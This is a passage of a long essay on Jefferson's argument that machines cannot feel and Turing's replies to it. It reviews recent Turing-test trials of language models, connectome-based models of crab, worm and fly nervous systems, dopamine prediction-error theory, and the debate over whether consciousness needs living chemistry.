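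Turing first replied in *The Times* of 11 June 1949, saying he did not think one could "even draw the line about sonnets". He added that the comparison was perhaps a little unfair because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. In his 1960 postscript, Jefferson recalled that Turing had been sure a machine would "soon" write a sonnet that another computer might enjoy.

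Turing gave a fuller answer in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he quoted Jefferson's demand at length and called it the argument from consciousness. He argued that if we can be sure a machine thinks only by being the machine, then we can be sure another person thinks only by being that person. This leads to solipsism, the view that one can be certain only of one's own mind. People avoid it by the "polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing was confident that Jefferson was no solipsist and expected him to accept the imitation game as a test.

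Turing then imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which began by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call answers like these "an easy contrivance" if the machine could keep them up. He said there was some mystery about consciousness, but denied that people had to solve it before they could answer the question about machines.

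Wolfe Mays, a Manchester philosopher who had attended the seminar, defended Jefferson in *Can Machines Think?* (1952). He argued that Turing had offered a false choice between solipsism and the imitation game. Jefferson could reject both, because people are directly aware of their own states and can have indirect knowledge of other people's. Mays read Jefferson as making a claim about causes, "felt being the operative word". On this reading, the same sonnet might come from feelings, a bank of relays or a regiment of monkeys at typewriters, but only the first would count as thinking.

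Mays was right that Turing's alternatives do not cover every position. But if feeling is a matter of hidden causes, Jefferson needs a way to find out which causes are at work. People can infer one another's feelings from the likeness of their bodies as well as from what they say, and Jefferson's physiology could support that inference. A machine has no glands or blood, so its words are weaker evidence of feeling than the same words from a person, though this does not show that a machine cannot feel.

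Turing also answered the claim that a machine could never do certain things, such as be kind, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought that people generalised from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, had little storage and were built for narrow purposes. In his view, saying that a machine could not vary its behaviour much just meant that it could not have much storage. He also suspected that many of these objections were the argument from consciousness in disguise. When someone explains how a machine could do one of these things, he wrote, people think the method "really rather base" because it is mechanical. He gave Jefferson's remark about artificial signalling as an example.

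Jefferson replied in his 1953 address, which Gonçalves quotes. He described Turing as believing that "we have no right to deny self-consciousness to the machines" because they can make choices. This misses the point of Turing's 1950 argument, which relied on a machine's sustained and sensible answers, not merely its ability to choose.

### Did the imitation game answer the tortoise?

Turing introduced the imitation game as a contest between a man, who tries to make a questioner believe that he is the woman, and a woman, who tries to help the questioner. A machine then takes the man's place. Scholars have long wondered why Turing included gender in the game, and Gonçalves proposes that he was answering Jefferson's remarks on sex hormones. Jefferson had put a mechanical tortoise beside a real one to expose the imitation, and Turing's game puts a real woman or man beside the imitator for the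 same purpose. Gonçalves adds that this second player appears in Turing's 1950 test but not in the versions of 1948, 1951 and 1952.

The evidence for this interpretation is circumstantial. Turing quoted the words "be charmed by sex" from the oration, but Gonçalves acknowledges that Turing never answered the tortoise passage directly. The two heavy pencil marks in Turing's copy are beside the sonnet demand and the passage on Descartes. Turing could also have adapted an ordinary party game. In 2024 Gonçalves wrote that the design "may have been an ironic response" to Jefferson, but *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) states without qualification that Turing was mirroring Jefferson's thought experiment.

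Gonçalves goes further in the 2021 article, where he treats Turing's homosexuality, which the hormone treatment imposed on him in 1952 failed to change, as proof that Jefferson was wrong. This does not follow, because Jefferson said that sex hormones introduce peculiarities of behaviour, not that they determine whom a person desires.

Whatever Turing intended, the imitation game is relevant to Jefferson's claim, because a man who passes as a woman in writing does so without a woman's hormones. Turing argued that a questioner could not exploit the continuity of the nervous system, and he could have argued in the same way that written answers need not reveal a difference in glands.

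### Trials of the imitation game

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) tested the behavioural claim directly in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. The 284 participants were students in San Diego and people recruited online. Each questioner exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. In some versions, the experimenters told the model to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. A questioner who guessed would be right 50 per cent of the time on average.

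| System | How often questioners took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without it | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the persona | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 convinced questioners more often than the real people did. Turing had predicted in 1950 that questioners would be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time after five minutes, and the two stronger models fooled them that often even without the persona. About half the conversations included questions about opinions, emotions, humour or personal experience, the kind of question Jefferson expected to expose a machine.

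The persona is a problem because an instruction to act like a shy young person is a form of coaching, and Gonçalves argues that Turing meant to exclude machines engineered specifically to pass. The time allowed also matters. In another 2025 study, *The Imitation Game According to Turing*, Sharon Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit and ran the man-and-woman game for comparison. All but one participant identified the machine. They used GPT-4 Turbo, an older and weaker model than GPT-4.5, so the result is little evidence of what later models could do under the same rules.

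In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked 1,634 people to distinguish poems by well-known poets from imitations by ChatGPT. The participants were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and in a second experiment people rated ChatGPT's poems more highly than the poets'. Most participants were not expert readers, but most of the people whom Jefferson expected to see the difference between a machine and a mind were not expert readers either.

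Longer companionship is closer to what Jefferson had in mind with the tortoise. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, a chatbot that people use as a friend or partner, stopped it from having erotic conversations. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that users reacted as if they had lost a partner, and many mourned, which suggests that at least some had not found the chatbot a disappointing mate.

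These results refute the claim that a machine without hormones cannot behave like a person in written conversation. They don't show that hormones are unimportant to that behaviour, because the models learned from text written by people who had hormones. They also don't test Jefferson's claim about feeling, which some present-day theorists defend by arguing that feeling needs living chemistry. A model that describes its evening plans because someone told it to play a shy young person is signalling "artificially" in Jefferson's sense, and the questioners' mistakes are no evidence that it felt anything.

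## Later experiments on chemical signals in nerve circuits

In 1949 nobody could properly test Jefferson's claim that nervous mechanisms make little sense apart from their chemistry, because no complete wiring diagram of a nervous circuit existed. Researchers now have several, so they can ask how much of a circuit's activity follows from its connections and how much depends on chemicals that the diagrams don't include.

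### The stomach ganglion of crabs and lobsters

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of nerve cells that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. It has only 26 to 30 cells, according to *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*. The ganglion produces two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm, which repeats about once a second, pumps and filters food. The gastric mill rhythm, which takes roughly 5 to 15 seconds per cycle, drives chewing. By the early 1980s, Allen Selverston, Eve Marder and other physiologists had identified the cells one by one and worked out most of their connections.

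*General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission* notes that the ganglion's circuits run in a dish of saline much as they do in a live animal. An experimenter can record from the nerves that lead to the muscles, add a chemical and see how the rhythm changes. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* lists more than 30 substances that modulate the ganglion. Some arrive as hormones in the blood, and nerve fibres from neighbouring ganglia release others.

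A modulator can even change which rhythm a cell takes part in. A cell type called LPG normally fires only with the pyloric rhythm. *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* (2024) reports that LPG fired in both rhythms when researchers applied a neuropeptide (a small protein-like messenger) and silenced one other cell. LPG's long bursts were in time with the gastric mill rhythm and its short ones with the pyloric rhythm. In 1991 Pierre Meyrand, John Simmers and Maurice Moulins reported a larger change in lobsters. Activity in a pair of modulatory neurons broke up three circuits and recruited their cells into a new one, which produced a rhythm suited to swallowing.

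The connections were the same before and after these changes, so someone with only the wiring diagram could not say which rhythm the cells would produce. This strongly supports Jefferson. The review *Dopamine* explains that this one modulator has such wide effects because it alters several of the currents across the cells' membranes, as well as the strength of their synapses. Altering the currents amounts to changing quantities such as g_K in Hodgkin and Huxley's equation. A modeller can include dopamine by changing the same quantities, but has to get their values from experiments on the chemistry.

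In 1993 Andrew Sharp, Marder and colleagues used a computer to imitate the effect of a modulator, the neuropeptide proctolin, on a neuron in a living ganglion. Their method, the dynamic clamp, measured the neuron's voltage, calculated the current that proctolin would have let through at that voltage, and injected that current through an electrode. Jefferson was right that the circuit's behaviour depends on its chemistry, but in this case a computer could reproduce a chemical's effect without the chemical, once physiologists had measured that effect.

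### Wired and wireless signals in a worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published its connectome, a map of the connections between them, in 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested how well that map predicts the way signals spread. They engineered worms whose neurons they could activate with light and whose neurons glowed more brightly when active. They held each worm still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the others. With 113 worms they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to meet their strict criterion.

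They then predicted the same responses with a computer model that took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, and its sign (whether it excites or inhibits) from the genes active in each cell. The model did better than chance at picking out pairs with large responses, but its overall fit was poor, with an R² score below zero. This means that predicting the same average value for every pair would have been more accurate. Adjusting the strengths and signs to fit the measurements helped only a little.

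To see whether chemistry explained the gap, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that could not properly release neuropeptides and some other modulators. Fewer pairs responded, and the responses matched the wiring model somewhat better, though still poorly. In 53 pairs, the second neuron responded in normal worms but reliably failed to respond in the mutants, so those pairs are good candidates for signalling purely by chemicals that drift between cells. Some of these signals acted in less than a second, so neuropeptides do more than slowly adjust background activity. But the match improved only slightly in the mutants, so leaving neuropeptides out of the model explains only part of its failure. The engineered worms were less active than normal ones, and drifting chemicals may work faster in an animal this small than in a mammal.

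Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped where such signals could travel. They took 92 pairings of a neuropeptide gene with the gene for a receptor that responds to the peptide, and found which neurons make each peptide and receptor. They counted two neurons as linked if one makes the peptide, the other has the receptor, and both have fibres in the same nerve bundle. On this count, peptides link 34 per cent of all possible pairs of neurons, while synapses link 2.5 per cent. Only about 5 per cent of the peptide links join neurons that also have a chemical synapse between them. The map shows possible routes, and the presence of a receptor does not show when a signal passes or how strong it is.

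In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, Matthew Creamer and colleagues at the same Princeton laboratory later trained a model on part of the 2023 recordings, allowing it connections only where the worm has synapses. The model predicted responses in worms left out of its training 92 per cent as well as was possible given how consistent the worms' responses were. A model with a scrambled connectome did much worse, and adding connections beyond the real ones did not improve the predictions. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, Andrew Leifer, who leads the laboratory, concluded that "most signaling is happening along the wires". Creamer added that wireless signals may still be very important for particular connections.

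The new result weakens the case that peptides caused most of the mismatch in 2023. It does not show that the connectome is enough without chemistry, because the model learned its connection strengths from worms with working neuropeptides. Those strengths may already include some of the peptides' effects.

### Predicting a fly's behaviour from its wiring

The best evidence against Jefferson comes from the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of about 127,400 neurons from the fly's brain connectome. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons determines how strongly one affects the other, and the predicted transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits. The researchers adjusted only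 one number, the effect per synapse. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly activated the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. After they shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only 1 of 100 simulations.

They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 did. It had predicted no effect for the other 95, but 4 of them also made it extend. The model was therefore right for 95 per cent of the types, though always predicting "no effect" would have been right for 87 per cent. It is more impressive that the model found 10 of the 14 types that worked. In the grooming circuit, recordings confirmed its prediction that one group of antennal neurons would strongly activate a particular cell and another group would not, even though both connect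 to it directly. Across 164 predictions of all kinds, the model was right 91 per cent of the time, or 84 per cent excluding the activation test.

Shiu and colleagues chose circuits that suited this approach, because feeding and grooming responses are quick and the model needs no internal states to produce them. The model wrongly predicted that a cell type called Usnea was unimportant for feeding. When the researchers disrupted a gene that Usnea cells need to process neuropeptides, living flies fed as poorly as if the cells were silent. The researchers expect the model to do badly wherever neuromodulation is extensive, as in hunger. De Tredern, Manceau and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding state-dependent neuropeptidergic modulation of reciprocally interconnected inhibitory neurons biases sensorimotor decisions*, found that diet changed how fly larvae reacted to a mechanical disturbance, because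 neuropeptides altered the balance between two types of inhibitory neuron.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, applied Shiu's method to 172,433 neurons of the brain and nerve cord and connected them to a simulated body. The body walked through nine arenas with 32 sources of odour behind obstacles:

| Condition | Odour sources reached |
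|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Rewired at random, with each neuron's number and signs of connections unchanged | 18% |
| Mushroom body (a centre for learning about odours) removed | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |

The model has no neuromodulators, so the real wiring evidently carries much useful information. But the researchers wrote the rule that compares odour on the fly's left and right and calculates the turn, while the network supplied only the balance between approach and avoidance. The network's odour code was also wrong, because any odour activated about 68 per cent of the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's main neurons, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a living fly. The researchers could correct this by cutting the strength of one class of synapses to 15 per cent.

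Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, show why such demonstrations call for caution. They attached a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The simulated fly walked like a real one, although worms have no legs, because the trained network alone produced the walking. Minnick and colleagues trained nothing and tested a rewired network under the same rules, so their result is better evidence about the wiring.

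These maps are also beginning to include hormone release. McKim and Zandawala's *Synaptic connectome of a neurosecretory network in the Drosophila brain* (2026) traces the connections of the fly's hormone-releasing neurons. Modellers can now see which neurons control a hormone's release, but they still need other experiments to find out what the hormone does in the body.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

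Jefferson thought that chemistry mattered most where behaviour depends on motive. Dopamine is a good test, because animals need it to learn what is worth pursuing. In experiments on monkeys, the physiologist Wolfram Schultz found that dopamine neurons at first fired in a burst when the animal received juice. After a light had signalled the juice many times, they fired at the light instead of the juice. If the juice did not come, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the time the juice was due.

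In 1997 Schultz and the theorists Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained all of this with a formula that computer scientists had developed for machines that learn from reward:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, and V is the total reward the animal expects from a given situation onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward prediction error, δ, measures how much better or worse things have turned out than the animal expected. The animal then corrects its expectation by adding a fraction α of the error, so V(now) becomes V(now) + αδ.

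Suppose the juice is worth 1, γ is 1 and α is 0.2. The light comes at unpredictable times, so the value just before it stays at 0.

| Trial | Error when the light appears | Error when the juice is due | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0 + 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 | 1 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.36 |
| After long training | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
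| Juice withheld after training | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.8 |

The errors match the bursts and the drop that Schultz recorded. Later experiments showed that dopamine can cause learning as well as accompany it. A rat that already expects food after one signal normally learns nothing about a second signal presented alongside the first, because there is no error to learn from. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons when the expected food arrived, and the rats did learn about the second signal.

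Other researchers dispute the formula. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued from a series of tests on mice that dopamine better fits a rule in which the animal looks back from a reward to find its cause. A 2023 preprint by Dennis Burke and colleagues reported that mice learned faster per trial when rewards were further apart, so leaving out up to 19 of every 20 pairings over a fixed time did not affect what they learned. A fixed α does not predict this. In 2025 Lechen Qian and colleagues defended prediction error. They gave mice extra rewards and found that dopamine responses to the original signal fell only if the extra rewards came without a signal of their own. The formula explains this result if the model also represents the time between trials, but Jeong's rule does not explain it. Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues found that same year that dopamine in one part of the mouse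 brain reflects how unexpected an action is, regardless of reward.

The dispute is over which computation dopamine carries out, and in which part of the brain. Both sides write their answer as an equation that a computer can follow, which counts against Jefferson's view that the influence of such chemicals sets animals apart from machines. Some fly models already include dopamine as an equation. Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, added a rule to a version of Shiu's model by which dopamine weakens a synapse in proportion to how strongly the odour activates the cell on its input side. After 30 pairings of an odour with punishment, the neurons that promote approach responded to the odour at 0.3 impulses a second instead of 11.3. A version that applied the rule to randomly chosen cells hardly learned. Asis took the rule from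 experiments on living flies, not from the connectome, and had to activate the dopamine neurons directly because the model has no sense of pain.

An equation for dopamine also doesn't describe pleasure. In 1989 Kent Berridge and colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the forebrains of rats. The rats stopped feeding themselves, but they still licked their lips as other rats do when the researchers put something sweet in their mouths. Berridge concluded that dopamine makes an animal want a reward, and that liking it depends on something else.

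### Whether feeling needs living chemistry

These experiments measured activity and behaviour, so they do not settle whether a machine could feel the emotion that Jefferson demanded behind a sonnet. Functionalists hold that a system is conscious if it is organised in the right way, whatever it is made of, while biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on properties of living things. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defended biological naturalism in "Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism" (2025).

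Seth argues that brains have no clean division between software and hardware. The same computer program can run on different machines, and only the order of its steps matters, not the time between them. A brain works in continuous time, and its signalling is bound up with the processes that keep its cells alive. The brain also constantly predicts and regulates the state of the body, including its temperature, blood chemistry and energy, and Seth thinks that emotions are how this regulation feels from the inside. Even single cells need regulation, because they must keep rebuilding themselves or die. A program can represent all this, but a simulated storm makes nothing wet, and Seth sees no reason to assume that a simulated metabolism feels anything.

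Functionalists reply that the storm is a poor comparison, because a simulated calculator really does add, and feeling may be more like adding than like getting wet. Their best-known argument is a 1995 thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that affect their neighbours in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour never changes, including what they say about pain or colour. If feeling depended on living cells, it would have to either vanish suddenly when one particular neuron was replaced, or fade while the person sincerely reported that it was undiminished. Chalmers finds both very implausible and concludes that the feeling stays.

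Seth doubts that such chips are possible. Lundh (2026), in a review of Seth's *Being You*, says the book opens by offering to replace the reader's brain with a machine that is "its equal in every way" as seen from outside. Seth thinks a part that did everything a neuron does, including exchanging chemicals with the cells and blood around it, might have to be another living cell. This is a serious objection to replacing the whole brain, and the worm's dense network of peptide signals shows how much a chip would have to copy. But the thought experiment only requires a chip to copy the cell's effects on other cells, not everything inside it. The dynamic clamp already does this for one effect of one peptide. Nobody has shown where such substitution would have to stop, although the neuron in that experiment was still alive.

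Functionalists can also point to general anaesthesia. The brain's cells stay alive and keep regulating themselves while the patient feels nothing, so life is not enough for feeling. The change is in how the cells signal to one another. Seth can accept this, since he claims only that life is necessary, but he then has to explain what metabolism contributes beyond keeping the signalling going. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) argues similarly that a simulated process differs physically from a biological one, but that this difference alone does not show that biology is necessary.

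Seth does not rule out consciousness in every artificial system. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* (2026) places him between the two camps because he thinks consciousness may be possible in more than one material. In "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" (2025), the philosopher Ned Block points out that advanced AI systems are the likelier candidates if only the right computations matter, but simple animals are if the biological mechanisms that carry them out matter too.
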